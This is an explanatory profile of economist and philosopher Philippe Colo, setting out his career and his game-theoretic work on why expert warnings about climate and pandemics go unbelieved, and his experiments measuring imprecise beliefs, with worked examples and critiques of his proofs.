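# Philippe Colo: career and research on expert advice

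## Who is Philippe Colo, and where has he worked?

Philippe Colo is a French economist and philosopher who studies how experts inform the public and why the public often does not believe them. As of 2026, he is a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Bern, in the Oeschger Centre for Climate Change Research and the Institute of Philosophy. He is also an associate researcher at ETH Zurich, in the Chair of Integrative Risk Management and Economics. Much of his work uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. His usual example is climate change, but he has also written about vaccination and the COVID-19 pandemic.

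His best-known paper, *Cassandra's Curse* (2022), uses game theory to explain why forecasts of rare disasters so seldom lead to an adequate response. The title refers to the Trojan prophetess whose true warnings nobody believed. Colo has since reworked the argument with Guillaume Pommey, an economist at Tor Vergata University of Rome, and they published the new version, *Communication Failure*, in July 2026.

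### Education and posts

Colo holds master's degrees in economics from ENSAE, a French school of statistics and economics, and in philosophy from Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. He then did a doctorate in economics at the Paris School of Economics. His supervisors were Jean-Marc Tallon, who works on decisions under uncertainty, and Stéphane Zuber, a welfare economist. He defended his thesis on 8 July 2021, and Paris 1 awarded the degree.

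Colo's thesis is listed as *A game-theoretical and experimental approach to expert-based knowledge* (2021) in the official record, but as "Essays on the foundations of expert knowledge" in a profile of him by the Oeschger Centre. The official record is more authoritative because it documents the degree itself, along with the defence date and supervisors. The other title may be an earlier one or a loose rendering. The thesis is 203 pages long and contains three independent essays: one on how experts communicate scientific models, one on measuring people's beliefs, and one on climate warnings.

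By the autumn of 2021 he was at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, the affiliation given on the title page of *Expert-based Knowledge* (Colo, 2021). This working paper, dated 13 October 2021, developed one of the thesis essays. In the acknowledgements, which touch on his doctoral period, he thanks Bocconi University in Milan for its hospitality and mentions several grants from the French national research agency.

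RePEc, the main online catalogue of economics papers, still lists Colo at Duisburg-Essen's Mercator School of Management, but the entry is out of date. Economists maintain their own entries in the catalogue, and his was last updated on 30 March 2022, according to EconPapers' *Details about Philippe Colo*, which draws on the same data. Six months later, the cover of *Cassandra's Curse* listed him at ETH Zurich.

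In Zurich, Colo worked in two research groups at once. He did economics at ETH, in the chair with which he is still associated, and philosophy at the University of Zurich, in the Zurich Epistemology Group on Rationality. Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, lists him there as a member of Anne Meylan's team. Meylan specialises in the ethics of belief, which concerns what people ought and ought not to believe. According to her PhilPapers profile, she and her team won a grant to study suspension of judgment, the state of neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. Colo took up this topic after his doctorate, so the Zurich group probably had some influence on his direction.

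When Colo moved to Bern, he took up a newly created post on social tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change in society spreads by itself. He told the Oeschger Centre that job applicants usually have to put a few things in perspective, but that for this post he "could just tell the truth". The post belongs to both a political science group and a philosophy of science group, which explains his remark. The philosopher Vincent Lam and the political scientist Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen lead the project, and the Oeschger Centre funds it.

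Sources differ slightly on what Colo does in Bern. His staff entry at the University of Bern attaches him to a different project, "The Epistemology of Climate Change", which Lam also led. But the university's *Climate change and Philosophy*, an overview that covers the spring semester of 2026, lists that project as recently completed and assigns Colo to the one on social tipping points. The overview is newer, so it is more reliable for his current work. The two projects overlap, since Philosophie.ch describes the earlier one as covering tipping points "in natural and social systems" as well as the foundations of climate modelling.

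### What connects the philosophy and the economics

Colo traces his research to his master's dissertation in philosophy and to a fascination with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC synthesises what scientists know and advises decision-makers, and Colo says he is still trying to figure out how one body can do both.

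An adviser has to get the evidence right, but usually also cares about what the listener does next. A listener who knows this may wonder whether the adviser has slanted the summary to produce the desired result, even when the adviser is honest.

During his doctorate, Colo worked on the advisory half of the problem. He used decision theory, the formal study of choice, to examine how people decide when they do not know which scientific model is right, and game theory to examine what happens when expert and listener want different things. He then turned to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, to study the other half, how to synthesise knowledge. At Bern he has been trying to combine the two halves within the philosophy of science.

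Colo was already combining philosophy with mathematics in November 2018. His slides from that month, *What's the Science?*, begin with a philosophical claim that science is a collection of models, each of which explains what we observe in its own way, and none of which is the single permanent truth about the world. He inferred that an authority who speaks for science cannot prove to outsiders that its preferred model is the best one. His mathematical model therefore assumes that the expert can make claims but cannot certify them. The IPCC was already one of his examples, along with health authorities that recommend vaccination and companies that sell a technology based on a scientific theory.

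It seems fair to treat the listener as dependent on the expert's word about a slow process such as climate change. Outsiders can check some scientific claims, at least roughly, by looking at whether past predictions came true, but for slow processes that check may come too late to guide the decision.

"Conceptually, philosophy and economics are very close to each other," Colo told the Oeschger Centre, adding that their publication cultures and career opportunities are not. As an economist, he predicts whether a listener will believe an expert, and as a philosopher he asks whether the listener would be right to. He combines the two because, he says, one has to understand what justifies people's beliefs in their own eyes to assess how they behave. He applies this approach to climate-related behaviour, the acceptance of mRNA vaccines, and teaching practices that differ by gender.

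Colo's work overlaps with philosophy most obviously on the subject of testimony. Philosophers use the word for any case in which a person believes something because someone else said it, which covers most of what anybody knows about the climate or viruses. The bibliography of Colo's *Expert-based Knowledge* includes both philosophers of testimony and game theorists. John Hardwig, for instance, argued in 1985 that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has that evidence. Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and one of his answers was to look at their interests and biases.

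Colo's contribution to this debate is a paper called "Justification of testimony in the presence of epistemic conflict of interest". Basil Müller, another member of the Zurich group, also uses the term "epistemic conflict of interest" in *Epistemic Dependence, Cognitive Irrationality, and Epistemic Conflicts of Interests* (2022). He starts from the case of a person who relies on someone else for true beliefs. People are often disposed to hold and pass on beliefs that are false but useful to them, so those who rely on them may end up worse informed. This can happen without lying, because the speaker may sincerely believe the falsehood. The problem is therefore wider than the one in Colo's economic models, where the expert knows the truth and chooses what to say.

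He is also interested in pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified. For example, a vague memory that a sandwich contains no peanuts may be good enough for someone who dislikes them but not for someone with an allergy, although the evidence is the same. Moral encroachment extends the idea to moral stakes, so that a belief about a stranger based on statistics about the stranger's ethnic group may need more support than an equally probable belief that could wrong nobody. Colo considers these ideas central to some of the most important problems that climate change causes. If stakes matter in this way, two people who read the same climate report could reasonably disagree about whether its evidence is enough to justify a conclusion, because a mistake would harm one of them far more.

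In his work on social tipping points, which belongs to the philosophy of science, Colo compares the ways researchers model the concept. A classic example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a small detail in a model can change the outcome. In a crowd of a hundred people, one will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person riots. A model that recorded only the average willingness to riot would barely distinguish the two crowds. Anyone who hopes that a small policy will tip a society towards clean energy therefore has reason to ask what kind of model supports that hope.

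He is also interested in causality and ethics in statistics, and in versions of game theory that give ethics a role in how players reach a stable outcome. In the spring 2026 semester, he and Lam taught a seminar at Bern called "Philosophical foundations of climate change economics and policy".

### The concepts his papers use

Colo's economic papers rely on a few ideas from game theory. The first is the *public bad*, a harm that everyone bears and that each person adds to for private gain. Suppose ten friends split a restaurant bill equally, and each can order a dessert that costs 10 francs and gives 4 francs' worth of pleasure. The bill is the public bad. Greenhouse gas emissions have the same structure, with countries or consumers in place of the friends.

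An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. In the restaurant, ordering dessert adds only 1 franc to a person's share of the bill, so everyone orders one, and each pays 10 francs for something worth 4. All ten would be better off if nobody ordered dessert. But a friend who skips it alone saves 1 franc and gives up a dessert worth 4, so everyone ordering dessert is an equilibrium.

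A *prior* is what listeners believe before they hear the expert. Someone in Bern who has not seen a forecast may put the chance of rain at 30% and leave their umbrella at home. A forecast would give them a better estimate if they trusted it, but if they ignored it they would still act on the 30%.

*Cheap talk* is communication that is free to send and that the listener cannot verify, such as a used-car seller praising the engine to a buyer who has no mechanic at hand. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. If two friends want to meet and one names a café, the other has every reason to believe it, because both want the same thing.

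Most of Colo's work on communication builds on a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about experts whose interests differ slightly from their listeners'. Crawford and Sobel showed that such an expert can at best convey a coarse range, never the exact truth. Suppose a physiotherapist can see how much rest an injury needs, anywhere from zero to ten weeks, with every length equally likely. The patient wants to rest for exactly that long, but the physiotherapist is more cautious and would like the patient to rest one week longer.

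If the patient took exact figures at face value, the physiotherapist would always add a week. The patient would foresee this and subtract it, the physiotherapist would then add more, and precise figures would lose their meaning. The physiotherapist can still communicate by saying only "a short rest" for injuries that need less than three weeks and "a long rest" for the others. The patient then rests for the average of the range, which is one and a half weeks for "short" and six and a half for "long". When the injury needs exactly three weeks, the physiotherapist would like the patient to rest for four, which is equally far from both responses. Three weeks is therefore the *cut-off*, the state of the world at which the expert is indifferent between the milder and the more alarming message. The physiotherapist prefers to say "short" below it and "long" above it, so has no reason to mislead,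 and the patient can believe both messages.

This is an *informative equilibrium*, meaning one in which the expert's message changes what the listener believes. If the physiotherapist and the patient disagree by one week, the physiotherapist can convey at most two ranges. If they disagree by half a week, three are possible. If they disagree by two and a half weeks or more, no message is credible, and the patient relies on the prior.

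Crawford and Sobel took the disagreement between expert and listener as given. In Colo's work on climate, it arises because pollution is a public bad. Each polluter counts only its own share of the damage, as each friend in the restaurant counts only 1 franc of a 10-franc dessert, while an expert who cares about everyone's welfare counts all the damage. In Colo and Pommey's account, the expert and the public can therefore disagree about how much to emit even though the expert wants only what is best for the public as a whole.

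## What did he find about uncertain beliefs and expert advice?

In *Expert-based Knowledge*, which began as the first essay of his thesis, Colo asks what experts can convey when they know which scientific model is most likely to be right but cannot prove it. A model assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. In his running example of an epidemic, the virus is either highly contagious or not, and each model gives a different probability that it is. An epidemiologist knows the most likely model, and a politician decides how far to restrict social life. The epidemiologist always wants somewhat tighter restrictions than the politician, for instance because the epidemiologist gives more weight to infections that people pass on to others.

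Because this is cheap talk, the epidemiologist, like the cautious physiotherapist, can credibly name only a range that contains the right model. The ranges get wider as the disagreement grows.

Colo adds a different kind of listener to Crawford and Sobel's framework. A politician who hears "between 10% and 30%" may have no idea which figures in that range are more likely. Colo mainly studies a listener who is very averse to such uncertainty. This listener judges each policy by the model in the range that makes it look worst, then picks the policy whose worst case is least bad.

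### Why alarming models may not get through

Suppose restrictions run from 0 to 1, and the politician's ideal level equals the probability that the virus is highly contagious. At a probability of 20%, the politician wants 0.2 and the epidemiologist wants 0.3. Suppose overreacting to a mild virus is as bad as underreacting to a dangerous one. The worst model for the politician is then 50%, because any policy has an even chance of being badly wrong. To guard against the worst case, the politician chooses 0.5 if the range includes 50%, and otherwise acts on the figure in the range closest to 50%.

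Under these assumptions, the epidemiologist can credibly send at most three messages: "below 10%", "10% to 30%" and "above 30%". The politician responds with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. When the true figure is 30%, the epidemiologist would prefer a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.5, so 30% is a cut-off.

The epidemiologist cannot split the top range any further. If they tried to distinguish "30% to 70%" from "above 70%", the politician would respond with 0.5 and 0.7. But an epidemiologist who knew that the figure was 55% would want a response of 0.65. That is closer to 0.7 than to 0.5, so they would say "above 70%", as they would for any figure above 50%. The politician would expect this and could no longer conclude from the message that the figure was above 70%. An epidemiologist who knows that the probability is 90% therefore cannot get the politician to respond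 with more than 0.5.

A smaller disagreement makes the ranges below 50% finer, but the epidemiologist can never distinguish one model above 50% from another, because the politician is averse to uncertainty. If the politician averaged over the models instead, the epidemiologist could distinguish 60% from 90% if the disagreement were small enough.

The barrier also disappears if a contagious virus is clearly the worse outcome, however well the politician responds to it. The politician then acts on the highest figure in any range, and the epidemiologist can send five messages, each covering 20 percentage points, up to "80% to 100%". Colo calls science "consensual" in this case and "divided" in the earlier one. The labels describe whether a higher probability of one particular state is always worse for the listener, which depends partly on the listener's preferences. They are a little misleading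 because they do not describe whether scientists agree. Consensus helps only if the listener's fear and the expert's advice point in the same direction, and no message is credible if they point in opposite directions.

Colo suggests that something like this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Early on, decision-makers could not rule out a virus so deadly that it would be worse than any alternative, and even models that called for drastic restrictions were influential. Later, many saw excessive restrictions as a comparable threat, and those models lost influence. This illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because fatigue with restrictions could have produced the same pattern.

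Colo has described this result in two ways that seem to contradict each other but can both be right. In *Communicating about Confidence* (2024), the apparent successor to this paper, he writes that ambiguity aversion makes it easier to convey bad news and impossible to convey good news. In the earlier summary of *A game-theoretical and experimental approach to expert-based knowledge*, he wrote that the most "pessimistic" models cannot be communicated. A 90% chance of a contagious virus is pessimistic about the virus, but in the example it is better news for the politician than a 50% chance, because the politician knows what to prepare for.

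### The problem of measuring an imprecise belief

Colo argues that expert advice will generally leave people with a probability interval rather than a single figure. For example, a politician might learn only that a probability lies between 10% and 30%. To find out whether people really hold such beliefs, researchers have mostly asked them to state a range, but people have little reason to think hard about an answer that has no consequences for them. Economists prefer to infer beliefs from bets with real money.

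Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, developed a way to do this for probability intervals. Mohammed Abdellaoui and Brian Hill both work at the business school HEC Paris and for the French research organisation CNRS. Abdellaoui and colleagues first circulated the work, with two experiments, in December 2021. The *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading economics journal, later accepted the paper and, in May 2026, posted a manuscript with three experiments.

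The usual betting method uses an urn with a known mix of red and blue balls. A person compares two bets, one paying €20 if it rains tomorrow and the other paying €20 if they draw a red ball. The experimenter varies the share of red balls until the person finds the two bets equally attractive. That share is the person's *matching probability* (MP) for rain. If the person has a single probability of rain in mind, the matching probability equals it.

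For someone with a probability interval, the matching probability also depends on their ambiguity attitude, meaning how far they dislike or like betting when the probabilities are unknown. A common model describes this with a number α between 0 and 1:

MP = α × lower bound + (1 − α) × upper bound

A person with α = 1 considers only the lower bound, and someone with a smaller α also gives some weight to the upper bound.

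Suppose Anna thinks the chance of rain is between 0.30 and 0.60, and her α is 0.7. Her matching probability for rain is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.39. Her interval for no rain is 0.40 to 0.70, which gives 0.49. Ben's interval for rain is much narrower, from 0.39 to 0.51, but his α is 1, so his matching probability for rain is also 0.39. His interval for no rain is 0.49 to 0.61, which again gives 0.49. Anna and Ben have different beliefs and attitudes, but the method gives identical results for both because it provides only two equations for three unknowns: the two bounds and α.

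### How a partly unknown urn solves it

The solution, which builds on theoretical work Hill published in 2023, is to compare the event with an urn whose contents are only partly known. For example, an urn might hold 100 balls, of which at least 30 are red, at least 40 are blue, and the other 30 could be any mix of the two colours. The chance of drawing red is then between 0.30 and 0.60, and the chance of blue is between 0.40 and 0.70.

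These are Anna's intervals for rain and no rain, so she is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on red, and between betting against rain and betting on blue. Ben would not be indifferent with this urn, because the one that matches his beliefs has at least 39 red balls and at least 49 blue, with only 12 unknown. Once the experimenter finds the urn that makes a person indifferent on both bets, its interval for red is that person's interval for the event.

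This works because the person applies the same α to the urn and to the event. Call the person's interval L to U, and the urn's interval for red r to s. (The upper bound s is 1 minus the minimum share of blue.) The two indifferences then simplify to:

α(r − L) + (1 − α)(s − U) = 0

(1 − α)(r − L) + α(s − U) = 0

Adding the equations gives (r − L) + (s − U) = 0, so the urn's interval has the same midpoint as the person's. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2α − 1)[(r − L) − (s − U)] = 0. For any α other than 0.5, the bracketed term must be zero, so r − L and s − U are equal. Since they also add up to zero, both are zero, and the urn's interval is the same as the person's.

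If α is 0.5, the second condition is true of any urn, so it is uninformative. A person with this α cares only about the midpoint of their interval. If the interval were 0.30 to 0.60, they would be just as happy with an urn of exactly 45 red and 55 blue balls.

To find the right urn, the experimenter has to determine both the minimum number of red balls and the minimum number of blue balls. The subject first makes at most 12 pairs of choices between bets on the event and bets on various urns, which narrow down the interval. The result then appears on a slider with two cursors, one for each number. The subject can check what each setting implies, change it, and confirm. Only the confirmed choices count for payment.

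### What the experiments found

The three experiments involved 233 students in France, who each attended an individual session of about an hour. Each student received €10. At the end, a computer picked one of the student's choices at random, and the student played that bet for another €20.

In the first experiment, 101 subjects bet on the colour of a chip from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips. All they knew about each bag was the result of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, a quarter or half of which had been green. In the second, 80 subjects bet on the minimum temperature in Paris and in Sydney on a random day of the previous November to March, for example that it was 2°C or lower in Paris. In the third, 52 HEC students bet on the marks of a random candidate in two of the school's entrance exams, which they had sat themselves. One was in maths. The other was a text summary, whose marking students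 consider less predictable.

Almost everyone had imprecise beliefs, with 230 of the 233 subjects giving intervals with an average width above zero. The chips provide the clearest evidence that the intervals measure something real, because the experimenters controlled how much each subject knew. 49 of 51 subjects gave a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100 when half the earlier draws were green, and 45 of 50 did when a quarter were green.

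Abdellaoui and colleagues also compared the intervals with the probability that a textbook statistician would calculate from the same draws. That probability fell inside the interval 80% of the time. This is a weaker test, at least for the small samples, because an interval from about 20% to 80% will contain most reasonable answers.

The pattern was similar but less clear for natural events. For the median subject, the average interval was 23 percentage points wide for Paris and 28 for Sydney, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the exams, the widths were 9 points for maths and 14 for the text summary, a significant difference. In the thesis summary, Colo concluded that people who believe they have more expertise hold more "accurate" beliefs. "Precise" would be a safer word, because a narrow interval can still be wrong.

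The temperature answers were also less coherent. A minimum of 5°C or lower must be at least as likely as a minimum of 2°C or lower, but some subjects' answers implied otherwise. For Paris, the ordinary matching method produced about as many such errors, so the new method probably did not cause them. In the exam experiment, subjects could review all their answers for an exam together, and the vast majority were consistent.

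### Is it enough to ask people for a range?

In the chip experiment, subjects also stated intervals directly, without payment. For each bag, one group made bets while the other stated an interval. The table gives the median interval width in percentage points.

| Earlier draws | Share green | Width from bets | Stated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48 | 50 |
| 4 | 50% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 25% | 33 | 50 |
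| 20 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are roughly right in aggregate but may exaggerate imprecision when people have a lot of information. The table arguably supports a harsher reading, since the median stated width was 50 points for five of the six bags and so hardly changed with the amount of evidence. The researchers also found that people with wider intervals under one method tended to have wider intervals under the other, but the correlation was only 0.23. Stated intervals may therefore be good enough for comparing averages in a large survey, but they are a poor measure of how uncertain a particular person is.

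The new method can also measure α. For Paris temperatures, the researchers also collected ordinary matching probabilities, which they combined with the intervals to solve for α. The median was 0.80, so a typical subject gave the lower bound four times as much weight as the upper bound. Earlier researchers had estimated α by assuming that a person's intervals are equally wide for all events of the same kind. The exam data contradict that assumption, but the Paris data are compatible with it, and the older approach gives almost the same value for them, 0.82.

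### How far to trust the method

The most important assumption is that people have the same attitude to urns as to events. If they do not, α does not cancel out. Suppose Anna's α is 0.7 for rain but 1 for urns, perhaps because she suspects a trick. Her bets would then match Ben's urn, and the method would report an interval of 0.39 to 0.51 instead of her real one of 0.30 to 0.60, which is the confusion it was meant to remove.

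Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that an ambiguity attitude is a taste, so it should carry over from one situation to another. Economists already assume that people value money in the same way whether or not they know the odds. That precedent makes the assumption a normal one in economics but doesn't show that it is true, and the experiments do not measure the two attitudes separately. A 2011 finding by Abdellaoui and other colleagues gives some reason to doubt it: people's willingness to bet depends on where the uncertainty comes from. That could be because their intervals differ between sources, as the new model implies, or because their attitudes do.

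Other worries seem less serious. The opening series of choices searches in the wrong direction if a subject's α is below 0.5, but the evidence suggests that most subjects were above 0.5, and anyone could correct the result on the slider. Subjects could also misreport an interval to influence which bets the computer might pick. The best way to do so would be to give extreme answers, such as 0 to 1, and only one subject did that for more than half of the events.

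The practical limits may matter more for Colo's work on expert advice. The procedure is too long for most surveys, although the researchers suggest that simpler versions could be developed. It also requires bets that can be settled, which is easy for last winter's temperatures but not yet possible for the climate of 2100. The researchers note that analysts often ask experts to choose between hypothetical bets, and they propose using their method the same way. Experts would have no money at stake, but they would still have to compare the event with a concrete urn instead of just naming a range.

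## Why does "Cassandra's Curse" say that true warnings are ignored?

In *Cassandra's Curse*, Colo argues that people ignore true warnings because they know the expert has a motive to exaggerate. He starts with the myth, in which Cassandra foresees that her brother Paris will cause a war if he brings Helen to Troy. Cassandra cares about all Trojans, but Paris also cares about Helen and may think her worth a war. If he believed whatever Cassandra said, she would do better to exaggerate the danger. Paris knows this, so he discounts her warning even when it is accurate.

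Colo thinks climate scientists are in a similar position. He notes that surveys suggest three main reasons why people resist measures such as carbon pricing: they would rather leave the effort to others, they find the science too complex to judge, and they distrust scientists. His model assumes the first two, and the third follows if the expert cares about everyone's welfare.

### From thesis chapter to Oxford working paper

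The argument began as the third essay of Colo's thesis, *A game-theoretical and experimental approach to expert-based knowledge*. In the thesis summary, he wrote that no information can pass from the expert to the public in equilibrium, without mentioning any exceptions. His paper dated 30 November 2021 rules out communication only when there are many polluters or when damage is low.

Colo posted that paper on the Munich Personal RePEc Archive (MPRA), where economists deposit their own work. On 13 January 2022 he added a revised version, whose abstract has only small wording corrections. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published the paper in September 2022 as Working Paper 12-2022. GPI was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 to July 2025, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. Much of its work concerned the long-term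 future and existential risk.

Colo seems to have been one of the outside scholars in GPI's working paper series, since GPI's publication list marks staff and affiliates and his name has neither mark. How the paper reached the series is unclear. The programme of the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2021) lists no talk by him, and a profile by the Oeschger Centre mentions no visit to Oxford. Colo's supervisor Stéphane Zuber co-wrote two papers on the same list, which is a possible link, but there is no evidence that Zuber played a part.

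The GPI abstract no longer mentions climate change. Both abstracts open with the question of why forecasts of "exceptional or rare events" fail to produce an adequate response. The 2021 abstract then covers greenhouse gases and the complexity of climate science, whereas in the GPI version Colo refers only to a public bad with uncertain damage. The broader framing suits an institute concerned with many kinds of catastrophe.

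However, the mathematics of the 2021 model is not specific to rare events. Rarity matters only because it leaves people with no experience to check the expert against. Colo's other examples are a new kind of pandemic and the first mass use of mRNA vaccines, which people could not judge from their experience of older vaccines. He also made the climate argument in *Why are Scientific Forecasts Regarding Climate Change Unable to Trigger its Mitigation?* (2022), a paper for the *Revue française d'économie* that surveys existing research and contains no new model.

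### What the expert wants people to believe

The public bad in the 2021 model is emissions. N people each choose a level, e, and a person's payoff is the benefit of their own emissions minus the damage from everyone's:

e − (ω/β) × (the sum of e^β over all N people)

How bad the damage is depends on ω, which is equally likely to take any value between a and b. β, which is greater than 1, measures how steeply damage rises as a person emits more. Doubling a person's emissions multiplies the damage they cause by four if β is 2 and by eight if β is 3. Colo calls β the "severity" of damage, so low severity in his abstract means a low β rather than a low ω.

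Only the expert knows ω. She sends everyone the same cheap-talk message, and then all N people choose their emissions simultaneously. She is utilitarian, so she wants to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

A slight increase in a person's emissions brings a benefit of 1 per unit and costs that person ω × e^(β−1) per unit in damage. People who expect a severity of x therefore emit until x × e^(β−1) equals 1, which gives:

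e(x) = (1/x)^(1/(β−1))

The expert counts the damage to all N people, so she wants them to stop when N × ω × e^(β−1) equals 1. They would do this if they believed that the severity was N times its true value. Suppose there are five people, β is 2 and the true severity is 2. If they knew the true severity, each would emit 0.5. The expert wants each to emit 0.1, as they would if they thought the severity was 10.

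In the model of "Cassandra's Curse", people expect the expert to exaggerate because she cannot tax or regulate them, and so has no other way to make them take account of the harm their emissions do to each other. If she were content with the emissions they choose for themselves, she would have no reason to mislead them, and they could believe her.

The payoff formula simplifies the climate problem by making the damage from one person's emissions depend only on how much that person emits. In reality, the harm from another tonne of carbon dioxide may also depend on how much everyone else has emitted. This simplification makes the model easy to solve, because each person's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

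### Why a large public believes nothing

As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can at best tell people which range the severity falls in. Colo checks whether she can do even that by asking whether a cut-off between two ranges can exist.

Take the highest cut-off, c. The alarming message means "between c and b", so people who believe it expect a severity of (c + b)/2. When the true severity is c, the expert wants them to act as if it were Nc. She can be indifferent between the two messages only if one leads to more emissions than she wants and the other to less. The alarming message must therefore make people at least as worried as she would like:

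(c + b)/2 ≥ Nc, which means c ≤ b/(2N − 1)

A cut-off must also lie above a, the lowest possible severity. If b/(2N − 1) is no greater than a, there is no room for one. Rearranging gives Colo's Theorem 1: no message can change what people believe if

N ≥ ½(1 + b/a)

If severity runs from 1 to 9, five people are enough for warnings to be ignored. Suppose the expert planned to send an alarming message only when severity is above 1.5. The message would make people expect a severity of 5.25, the midpoint between 1.5 and 9. But when the true severity is 1.5, she wants all five to act as if it were 7.5. She would therefore also send the alarming message at 1.5 and somewhat below it, so people could not trust it to mean "above 1.5". The same problem arises at every other cut-off, so people ignore the message and keep their prior expectation, a severity of 5.

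β does not appear in the threshold, so the result holds however steeply damage rises. The range of possible severities does matter. More uncertainty makes communication easier, because an alarming message can then move people's expectations further.

Colo's verbal explanation of this is partly wrong. He writes that if a is close to 0, communication is impossible even with two people, but his formula implies the opposite, because a smaller a makes b/a larger and raises the threshold. If severity ran from 0.01 to 9 instead of from 1 to 9, Theorem 1 would rule out communication only for groups of at least 451 people. He then writes, consistent with the formula, that a wide range requires more people for communication to fail.

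### Does the model show that people ignore an honest expert?

Colo writes that climate scientists generally tell the truth and that people ignore them anyway. The model supports a slightly different claim, because in equilibrium people's expectations about the expert's behaviour must be correct. If she always told the truth and everyone knew it, they would have no reason to ignore her. But, like the cautious physiotherapist, she would then gain by exaggerating, so always telling the truth cannot be an equilibrium.

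In the model, therefore, an expert who cares about the consequences cannot convince people that she is honest just by saying so. The conclusion that nobody believes honest scientists also requires the assumption that people wrongly suspect them of choosing their words for their effect. That assumption is plausible, and Colo cites evidence that people rely on trust when they cannot judge the science themselves. But it concerns how people see scientists, so it needs its own evidence.

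Colo also acknowledges that other mechanisms let some information through in real life. To isolate one obstacle to communication, he studies the extreme case in which people have only the expert's word to go on.

### Why a small group may not listen either

Theorem 1 leaves open whether an expert can inform a small group. By Colo's Theorem 2, no message is credible to two or more people when damage does not rise steeply (β is 2 or less).

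In an example with two people, a β of 2 and severity from 1 to 9, Theorem 1 does not apply because it requires five people. With a cut-off of 2, the mild message, "between 1 and 2", leads each person to emit 0.67, and the alarming message leads each to emit 0.18. When the severity is 2, the expert's ideal is for each person to emit 0.25. Because β is 2, she prefers whichever response is closer to her ideal, so she strictly prefers the alarming message.

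The printed proof contains an algebra mistake, a 4N that should be N, but there is a simple way to check the result. If people expect a severity of x and the true severity is ω, the expert's payoff per person is:

e(x) × (1 − Nω/(βx))

If N is at least β, then for any possible cut-off c, a mild message makes people expect a severity below c. When the true severity is c, the bracket is then negative, meaning that emissions do more harm than good. An alarming message raises x, which reduces emissions and makes the bracket less negative, or even positive. The expert is better off either way, so she strictly prefers the alarming message at every possible cut-off, and no cut-off can exist.

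This proves Theorem 2, because N is at least β when there are two or more people and β is 2 or less. It also proves the stronger result that communication fails whenever there are at least β people, however wide the range of severities and whichever values people think more likely. If β is 3, for instance, communication fails with three people, even where Theorem 1 would require five.

The value β = 2 therefore matters only because two people are the smallest group in which anyone can harm anyone else. Colo instead links it to "prudence", a technical term for a particular attitude to risk. People in his model are prudent when β is below 2, and he concludes that prudence always leads to communication failure. That is correct within the model, but communication also fails without prudence whenever N is at least β.

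The model allows some communication when the group is small, damage rises steeply and the range of severities is wide. For two people, a β of 4 and severities from 1 to 40, Colo's formulas give a cut-off at about 1.6, so the expert can credibly say whether the severity is below or above 1.6. People learn a fair amount if the news is very good and little otherwise. This equilibrium disappears when a third person is added.

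Colo suggests that an expert might convey something about the climate to a small group, because the possible warming covers a wide range and the damage could be severe. He is more pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccination. He argues that the consequences of low uptake were relatively predictable and the harm was closer to the benefit, so communication could fail even in a small group.

### How much depends on the details?

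Colo considers three changes to the model, the first of which is to people's prior. If they start out optimistic, communication becomes harder, because even an alarming message leaves them expecting a severity near the bottom of its range. If they start out very pessimistic, communication becomes easier but still fails once N exceeds b/a. With severities from 1 to 9, a group of ten would be too large whatever the value of β.

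His second change is to let the benefit of emissions level off as people consume more. The results stay the same after an adjustment to β, because they depend on how steeply damage rises relative to benefits.

The third is to let some people gain more from emissions than others. Colo does not solve this case, but he conjectures that it works similarly to a simpler model with two listeners, where an earlier result showed that talking to both is equivalent to talking to one listener with their average bias. This is an important gap in the 2021 paper because countries differ greatly in how much they gain from fossil fuels.

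### Is the silence a second tragedy?

The paper's subtitle is "A Second Tragedy of the Commons". In the familiar first tragedy, people emit too much even when they know how severe the damage is. In the second, according to Colo, the expert's concern for everyone's welfare destroys her credibility, so people also have to act without knowing what she knows. He claims that this lowers welfare further whenever his theorems rule out communication. He adds that she would commit in advance to telling the truth if she could.

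His own formulas support this claim only when there are fewer than β people. The table compares the average payoff per person when people know the truth with the average when they act on their prior. The figures are calculated from the payoff formula, with severity anywhere from 1 to 3. No message is credible in any of the three cases.

| People (N) | β | People know the truth | People act on their prior |
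|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.275 | −0.250 |

In the first case, people would be better off with the truth, as Colo claims. In the last they are better off without it.

In "Cassandra's Curse", true warnings are ignored because information about severity raises average emissions. Good news increases emissions by more than equally bad news reduces them. For example, when β is 2, people who know only that the average severity is 2 emit 0.5. People who know the exact severity emit 1 if it is 1 and 0.33 if it is 3, which averages 0.67 if both are equally likely.

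Whether this is harmful depends on N and β. In this model, the average damage each person suffers is N/β times the average benefit each person gets from emitting, whether they know the truth or act on their prior. Higher average emissions therefore leave people better off if N is smaller than β and worse off if N is larger.

Colo misses this because his proof uses the wrong emissions for uninformed people. He assumes that they emit the average of what informed people would emit, which is 0.67 in the example. They actually emit the amount that suits the average severity, which is only 0.5, so the proof overstates the harm of ignorance.

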